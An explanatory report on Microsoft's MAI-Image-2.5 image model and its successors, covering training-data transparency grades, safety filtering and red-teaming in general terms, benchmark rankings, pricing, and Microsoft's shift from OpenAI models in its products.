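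Better standards would help rights holders whose photographs appear on other people's websites, especially if the opt-out stayed attached to the image file. But rights holders would still need to know what a developer had collected to check whether it respected the opt-out, so the missing list of domains also weakens the industry's case.

### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab grade these summaries in a Mozilla-funded project. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading system, which uses 242 questions to produce two percentage scores. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether people can find, understand and act on it.

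The researchers weighted each question from 1 to 25 by how much they judged its answer to matter. In a section with two questions, weighted 25 and 1, answering only the first would earn 96%. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the graders assume that a developer's answers are correct unless something in the summary contradicts them. A high mark therefore doesn't mean that anyone has checked the data.

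The AI Accountability Lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gives that model's summary 70.12% for transparency, a C+ ("adequate"), and 46.2% for usefulness, a D+ ("inadequate"). The sections on crawled data and data processing, which rights holders need most, scored only 39.76% and 26.09% for usefulness. The lab found serious faults in several sections, including missing information about public collections, synthetic data and data processing.

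The lab has since graded the MAI-Image-2.5 summary as well. The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives it 71% for transparency and 46% for usefulness, so the grades are the same. This is no surprise, because Microsoft changed little besides the model's name and the dates. These faults appear in both versions:

- no list of crawled domains
- no link to the Wikipedia data, and no indication of which copy Microsoft used
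- one sentence on illegal content, which says only that Microsoft follows "applicable laws and best practices"
- an apparent editing slip, "Synthetic data used in training 2"
- "Coming soon" as the date of release in the EU

The last answer conflicts with the MAI-Image-2.5 model card, which gives 2 June as the EU release date. Microsoft also left the summary's version date at 19 March, about a month before it started training the new model. Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.5-Pro in July, and its *MAI Image 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2026) linked to the same summary, which still names only MAI-Image-2.5, although the template requires a summary to name every model it covers.

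The lab's overall grades seem more dependable than its scores for individual sections. Microsoft's summaries for MAI-Image-2, MAI-Image-2.5 and the later MAI-Image-2.6 describe public and private collections in identical words, yet the lab scored them very differently:

| Score | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections, transparency | 29 | 35 | 54 |
| Private collections, transparency | 89 | 89 | 23 |
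| Crawled data, transparency | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Overall transparency | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Overall usefulness | 46 | 46 | 50 |

The higher usefulness score for MAI-Image-2.6, which earned it a C instead of a D+, isn't good evidence of a better summary. The two models have the same mark in every section that the lab scored for usefulness in both evaluations. The difference comes from two sections that the lab had treated as not applicable to MAI-Image-2.5. The lab may have changed its questions or its interpretation of them between evaluations.

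Microsoft's summary scored about the same as the one its largest rival, OpenAI, published for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which received 69% for transparency and 42% for usefulness. Midjourney's scored 38% and 45%. Some other makers of image models have published much more useful summaries. Adobe Firefly's scored 71% and 82%, and the one for FIBO, an image model from Bria AI, scored 85% and 96%.

Vague summaries are common. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that no developer had identified the specific websites it crawled. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating whether the summaries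 comply with the law.

### Filters and red-teaming

Microsoft says it aims to reduce violent, gory, sexual and otherwise harmful images, even when a user asks for them. It removed sensitive images from the training data, which makes it harder for the model to produce similar ones. This can't prevent every harmful image, because the model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful picture. In the model card, Microsoft assumes that the model can still produce harmful images.

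Microsoft therefore also filters prompts and finished pictures. A prompt filter can stop an explicit request before the model runs, but it may miss a euphemism. An output filter checks the picture, so it can also catch a harmful result from an innocent prompt. How much the second filter adds depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each misses 10 out of 100 harmful requests, about one gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but all 10 do when they miss the same requests. Microsoft doesn't publish either filter's error rates or how often they block harmless requests, a problem that a reviewer of MAI-Image-2 had complained about.

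Microsoft tested these protections with red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried methods ranging from simple requests to advanced attacks, with help from experts on particular harms. They tested the model before and after Microsoft added protections. When an attack worked, they reported it to the developers, who tried to fix the problem, and then tested the model again.

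The model card describes this process but gives no results. Microsoft AI had disclosed slightly more about MAI-Image-2 in March. Its red team covered eight categories of harm, and the number of problems "decreased significantly" after several rounds of fixes. Microsoft AI gave no counts, so the size of the decrease is unknown. The remaining problems generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce. The company also judged the model's results to be similar to those of comparable image models.

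The MAI-Image-2.5 card omits all three findings and mentions only "multiple" categories. Microsoft's later *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) rates that model's safety as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but Microsoft hasn't published results for the prior version, so the baseline for this comparison is unknown.

A drop in the number of successful attacks wouldn't by itself show that the model had become safer, because the number almost has to fall when developers fix the attacks that testers have just found. A better test would use attacks the developers hadn't seen and report how many succeeded. It would also need to identify the version tested, because the model was still in training when it was released.

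### Real people, trademarks and misleading pictures

Microsoft lists violent and sexual images, pictures of public figures, and copies of trademarks or other protected material as common risks. Its rules forbid using the model to deceive people or impersonate real individuals. In the launch post, Microsoft says that images may reflect biases in the training data. It also extends its advice about checking for misleading details to financial and news-related work.

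Some of these risks grow as the model improves, since better lettering and packaging make it easier to produce a convincing fake product, and better shadows make a false news photo harder to spot. The greatest change from MAI-Image-2 is that users can upload photos of real people. The earlier model's safety tests therefore couldn't cover attempts to undress someone in an uploaded photo or place them in a compromising scene. If the new model keeps faces as recognizable as Microsoft claims, it would make such abuse more convincing. The card doesn't specify whether the red teams tested this, and it lists public figures but not private individuals among the common risks.

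To help people recognize misleading pictures as AI-made, some developers hide a watermark in the pixels that software can detect. Others attach a signed record of the picture's origin to the file, though a screenshot removes it. Microsoft mentions neither method in the model card or the launch post. Its products may still add such marks, but users can't assume so from these documents.

No one appears to have published an independent safety test of MAI-Image-2.5. Arena's voters choose the picture they prefer, and the AI Accountability Lab grades documents, so neither measures how often harmful requests succeed. An outside group could measure this by sending the same harmful prompts and photo-editing requests to Microsoft's model and its rivals. The test would also need harmless requests, because otherwise a service that refused everything would get a perfect score.

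## Successors and the model's standing, July to December 2026

Between July and November 2026, Microsoft released three image models above MAI-Image-2.5 in its range: MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, MAI-Image-2.6 and MAI-Image-2.7. MAI-Image-2.5's scores barely changed in that time, but it fell from third to thirteenth on Arena as newer models passed it.

### MAI-Image-2.5-Pro

Microsoft AI put the Pro version into public preview on 23 July for work where quality matters more than cost, such as detailed edits, exact lettering and the main picture of an advertising campaign. Input costs the same as for MAI-Image-2.5, but image output costs $106 per million tokens instead of $47. Rob Reilly of the advertising group WPP, an early customer for Microsoft's image models, called the accuracy of its lettering "a real breakthrough".

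Pro entered Artificial Analysis's editing ranking in first place. In text-to-image, though, it did no better than the cheaper model. Artificial Analysis had these text-to-image figures on 29 September:

| Model | Released | Score | Cost of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 2 June | 1103 ± 8 | $48.10 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 23 July | 1099 ± 8 | $108.50 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 14 August | 1148 ± 10 | $38.90 |
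| MAI-Image-2.6-Flash | 4 September | 1105 ± 9 | $19.50 |

Pro is 4 points behind MAI-Image-2.5, give or take about 11, so the two models are tied, and Pro is unlikely to be more than about 7 points better. Artificial Analysis had 13,917 samples for Pro, so a shortage of votes can't explain this result. Pro might still be worth the money for someone who mainly wants lettering, since an overall score mixes lettering with everything else. But Microsoft published no category scores for Pro in the announcement or the model card.

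Pro costs more than MAI-Image-2.5, although Microsoft reports the same pixel limit and the same 20 billion parameters for both. At $106 per million tokens, Pro's price of $108.50 per thousand images works out to 1,024 tokens per image, the same as for MAI-Image-2.5. Pro may take more denoising steps per image, which would use more chip time without changing the number of tokens, or Microsoft may simply charge more for it. The company hasn't explained the difference in price.

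### MAI-Image-2.6

Less than three weeks later, on 10 August, MAI-Image-2.6 took second place on Arena. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that it scored 79 points higher than MAI-Image-2.5 overall and 91 points higher in text rendering. Voters should therefore prefer its pictures to MAI-Image-2.5's 61% of the time overall, and 63% of the time when the prompt asks for text. This was the third generation in a row in which text rendering improved more than the overall score.

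MAI-Image-2.6 also closed much of the gap with OpenAI. Arena scored it 45 points below GPT-Image-2 and 20 above Grok Imagine Image 2.0, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Based on Arena's scores, GPT-Image-2 was expected to beat Microsoft's best model in 68% of pairings in late May and 56% by August.

Editing improved far less. The new model leads MAI-Image-2.5 by 19 points in Arena's single-image ranking, so voters should prefer its edits only 52.7% of the time. Customers who used MAI-Image-2.5 to touch up photos would have noticed little difference in quality.

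The new features mattered more for editing. Microsoft opened the model to the public on MAI Playground on 14 August and to Foundry developers on 4 September. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) also gives 4 September as the date of the model's EU release. On 27 October, Microsoft (2026) announced that the model had moved from preview to general availability in Foundry.

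One of these features is editing with up to five reference pictures. A customer can, for example, ask the model to combine a product photo, a brand's colour palette and a picture in the desired style. MAI-Image-2.5 takes only one picture per request in Foundry.

The model can also search Bing before generating an image, which helps with recent events or particular places. Microsoft warns that searching doesn't replace checking the result.

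The maximum picture size also rose, from 1,048,576 pixels to 2,359,296, the number in a square of 1536 by 1536. A widescreen slide can now measure 2048 by 1152 pixels, enough to fill a full-HD screen without enlarging. An edited 12-megapixel photo still comes back with only a fifth of its original pixels, about twice as many as before.

Google's Nano Banana 2 had offered all of these features since February, so Microsoft was catching up on them even as its scores passed Google's.

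### What MAI-Image-2.6 costs

Artificial Analysis lists MAI-Image-2.6 at $38.90 per thousand images, 19% cheaper than MAI-Image-2.5. Arena's late-November figures seem to contradict this, with a median cost of 9 cents per image for MAI-Image-2.6 and 5 cents for MAI-Image-2.5.

Picture size probably explains the conflict. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost at 1024 by 1024 pixels. A picture of 1536 by 1536 has 2.25 times as many pixels, and if the number of tokens rises in proportion, it costs 2.25 × 3.89 = 8.75 cents, which rounds to Arena's 9. Arena therefore appears to run the model at its largest size. If it also did this in August, some of the 79-point gain may come from sharper pictures, and customers who choose the smaller size might see a smaller improvement.

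Microsoft also released MAI-Image-2.6-Flash on 4 September. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) says Flash brings "that same level of quality" to fast, high-volume work. Artificial Analysis's voters preferred the full model, which scored 43 points higher. Flash did match MAI-Image-2.5, Microsoft's flagship three months earlier, at about 40% of the cost.

Microsoft AI says Flash makes pictures 2.8 times as fast as GPT-Image-2 at medium quality, with "72% greater efficiency". It doesn't define the 72% figure, which could mean that Flash produces 72% more pictures per chip, a 1.72-fold gain, or that it needs 72% less chip time for each picture, a gain of more than 3.5-fold.

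The same post claims the "best price-per-Elo performance in the world" for MAI-Image-2.6. Taken literally, this is price divided by Elo score, which means very little because only the differences between Elo scores matter. The ratio also favours very cheap models, however poor. On that measure, ByteDance's Infinity 8B, with 874 points on Artificial Analysis at $1.70 per thousand images, would easily beat MAI-Image-2.6.

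On 29 September, no other model on Artificial Analysis matched the full model's score at a lower price. The four models that scored higher also cost more, at $60 to $211 per thousand images. Meta's Muse Image, however, matched or beat Flash's score with 1112 points and cost $10 per thousand images, about half Flash's price.

By then MAI-Image-2.6 had fallen from second on 4 September to fifth in Artificial Analysis's text-to-image ranking. OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and the faster GPT-Image-2.5 Flare. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 was 5 points ahead of MAI-Image-2.6, a gap too small to distinguish from a tie.

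### One training run or three

Microsoft's documents suggest that MAI-Image-2.5, Pro and MAI-Image-2.6 may be stages of the same model. The table combines the model cards with the version dates that Microsoft (2026) gives in its Foundry guide for developers:

| Model | Version date in Foundry | Training dates | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 2 June | 17 April to "Ongoing" | 20 billion |
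| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 19 June | 17 April to "Ongoing" | 20 billion |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 31 July | 17 April to 22 July | 20 billion |

The simplest explanation is that Microsoft started one long training run on 17 April and released copies of the network as it improved. If so, MAI-Image-2.5 was 46 days into a 96-day run when developers got it, and the "ongoing" training mentioned in Microsoft's June card produced MAI-Image-2.6. This would help explain how the company gained 79 points in about ten weeks. The larger pictures don't rule this out, because companies often train image models on small images before larger ones.

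Microsoft doesn't say any of this. Under "model dependencies", it lists "N/A" on the cards for MAI-Image-2.5 and Pro, and on the card for MAI-Image-2.6 it says only that Flash is an optimised version of that model. It also describes both Pro and MAI-Image-2.6 as "rebuilt from the ground up", the phrase it had used for MAI-Image-2.5. One rebuild seems more likely than three that all began on the same day.

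The dates could be wrong, however, because Microsoft reuses a lot of text between documents. The MAI-Image-2.6 card gives an end date for training but still says it will be updated "as training completes", and it links to the data summary for MAI-Image-2.5. Pro's card describes training as ongoing on 23 July, a day after the end date in the later card. Microsoft may have copied the start date too, so the case for a single run is good but circumstantial.

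### MAI-Image-2.7 and Canvas

Microsoft previewed MAI-Image-2.7 on 27 October, the day MAI-Image-2.6 became generally available. According to DoNews' *微软发布MAI-Image-2.7-Preview图像编辑模型，全球排名第二*, the preview could only edit existing pictures, and developers couldn't yet build it into their own software. It was second in Artificial Analysis's editing ranking with 1193 points, behind GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. It did best at changing a picture's setting or style, where it led the next model by 24 points.

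The full release came on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for business customers, and included a Flash version. Both models can generate pictures as well as edit them, and both can leave the background transparent, so a designer doesn't have to cut out a logo or a product by hand. In a DoNews report, 杨 (2026) gives Microsoft's prices as about $35 per thousand images for the full model and $10 for Flash.

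Microsoft also launched Canvas, a workspace that runs on Flash. Users start from a prompt or a sketch, then select part of the picture and replace, move or restyle it. MAI-Image-2.5 had no setting in Foundry for marking the area to edit.

OpenAI had added something similar two weeks earlier. Its GPT-Image-2.6 models, released on 4 November, can edit a region that the user marks, according to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026). They can also produce vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size, and animated GIFs.

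At launch, MAI-Image-2.7 was first in Artificial Analysis's editing ranking with 1215 points, 4 ahead of GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at the maximum setting and, according to Microsoft AI, 65 ahead of MAI-Image-2.6. If each score had a margin of about ±9 points, as in the text-to-image ranking, the margin on the 4-point lead was about ±13, so the top two models could easily have ranked in the opposite order. The 65-point gain over MAI-Image-2.6 is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

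The model's low price is more impressive than its rank. Microsoft AI says the model costs 20% as much as GPT-Image-2.6, based on Artificial Analysis's figures. But that comparison uses OpenAI's most expensive setting, and Microsoft notes that such comparisons depend on the configuration and the task.

Arena runs OpenAI's 2.6 models at medium quality, and there the saving mostly disappears. Its art ranking of 29 November, which covers generation and not editing, gives these scores and median costs:

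| Place in art | Model | Score | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1422 | $0.04 |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (medium) | 1418 | $0.05 |
| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7 | 1376 | $0.03 |
| 6 | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare (medium) | 1372 | $0.02 |
| 7 | MAI-Image-2.6 | 1333 | $0.09 |
| 12 | MAI-Image-2.5 | 1276 | $0.05 |
| 13 | Nano Banana 2.1 | 1274 | $0.05 |

MAI-Image-2.7 still offers good value, since no model in the ranking scores higher for the same price or less, but OpenAI has strong alternatives at nearby prices. GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst costs two cents more, and voters should prefer its pictures to MAI-Image-2.7's 56% of the time. Flare costs a cent less and scores only 4 points lower.

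### Where MAI-Image-2.5 stood by late 2026

The table above ranks MAI-Image-2.5 for art prompts only. The most recent overall figures are from 26 October and come from LLMReference, a database of AI models that copies Arena's results. MAI-Image-2.5 was then thirteenth of 82 models, with 1253 ± 4 points. Its score was one point lower than in May, and it had 61,286 votes, almost twelve times as many as at launch. Later voters therefore judged it much as the early voters who put it in third place had.

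Its editing score was also stable. In Arena's ranking of 6 October, the model had 1401 ± 4 points from 190,081 votes, the same score as in August, but it had fallen from second place in June to fifth in August and ninth of 59 in October.

The art ranking overstates how well MAI-Image-2.5 compared with Google's models. In art, it is 2 points ahead of Nano Banana 2.1, which corresponds to winning 50.3% of pairings. But the highest-placed Google model in Arena's overall table of mid-November had 1327 points, 74 more than MAI-Image-2.5 had in October, so voters should prefer Google's picture about 60% of the time across all prompts. No Google model ranks above Nano Banana 2.1 in art, so Google's best model must be considerably weaker against Microsoft's in art than on the average prompt.

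The score of 1276 is higher than the 1256 Microsoft reported for art in June, but the increase does not mean that the model got better. Scores within a category depend on the competing models, and Arena has also changed which votes it counts.

### Whether Microsoft retired the model

LLMReference lists MAI-Image-2.5 as retired from Foundry on 1 October 2026, though the same page also labels it a preview. Microsoft's documents don't confirm the date, and those from September make it doubtful.

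Microsoft's developer guide of 4 September lists MAI-Image-2.5, Flash and Pro as previews alongside the two 2.6 models. Its setup instructions use MAI-Image-2.5 as the example, which would be an odd choice if the model were due to retire in less than four weeks. In late September, Microsoft's catalogue page still labelled the model a preview and had no retirement notice.

KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that Microsoft promises at least 30 days' notice before it retires a preview model. Customers should therefore have heard about a 1 October retirement by 1 September. On 6 December, KBY Technologies counted 29 models on Microsoft's schedule that were due to retire by the end of January. MAI-Image-2.5 isn't among them, but it would also be absent if Microsoft had already retired it.

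The date may also have been correct at first and then changed. Microsoft's June schedule listed 1 October as the retirement date for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by December the date had moved to 14 January. The June schedule doesn't list any MAI image model, so it can't show whether MAI-Image-2.5 ever had such a date.

By then, new customers had little reason to choose MAI-Image-2.5, because MAI-Image-2.6 was better and cheaper at the same picture size, and Microsoft supported it for production use.

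### Replacing outside models in Microsoft's products

In July, Microsoft AI described its goal as "Microsoft products, powered by Microsoft models". The company released seven models at Ignite in November, and gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026) interprets them as a way to replace outside models, including OpenAI's, with cheaper ones. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published that day, focuses instead on what customers spend, and claims that a new coding model offers 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Microsoft also saves when it uses the models itself, and Nadella and Suleyman had told employees in March that they wanted those savings.

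Microsoft has disclosed the following about its own image features:

| Product | Earlier image model | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | Choice of MAI-Image-1, DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o | MAI-Image-2.5 by default |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2, gradually from April | MAI-Image-2.5 for making new pictures from existing ones |
| OneDrive | Not disclosed | MAI-Image-2.5 by default for the main editing tasks |
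| Copilot | MAI-Image-2, gradually from March | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | GPT-Image-1.5 | Not mentioned |

Bing has gone furthest in replacing OpenAI's image models with in-house ones. OpenAI's models made nearly all of Bing's images in early 2025. By July 2026, Microsoft AI called Bing Image Creator "100% in-house by default", so users may still be able to pick another model.

Microsoft AI compares its costs in PowerPoint with those of GPT-Image-2, which suggests that OpenAI's model was the alternative but doesn't establish that PowerPoint had been using it. For OneDrive, Microsoft AI reports that the switch made editing 2.5 times as efficient at medium levels of use, again without naming the old model.

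The largest gap in the evidence concerns the Copilot assistants. In October, *Microsoft ya tiene uno de los mejores modelos de IA* (Palacios, 2026) suggested that MAI-Image-2.7 could power future Copilot features, but it didn't report any change. Microsoft hasn't published what share of the images its products generate comes from its own models, so outsiders can't tell how many still come from OpenAI's.

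Microsoft also continues to sell outside models to developers. Its June schedule kept GPT-Image-2 in Foundry until April 2027. Microsoft will remove four image models from the German company Black Forest Labs in January, but it names no replacement for them, so their removal isn't good evidence that it is pushing customers towards its own models.

Adobe plans to offer MAI-Image-2.6 in Firefly, its AI image service, and presents the model as one more choice for its users. The design company Figma is adding MAI-Image-2.7 to its Weave tool.
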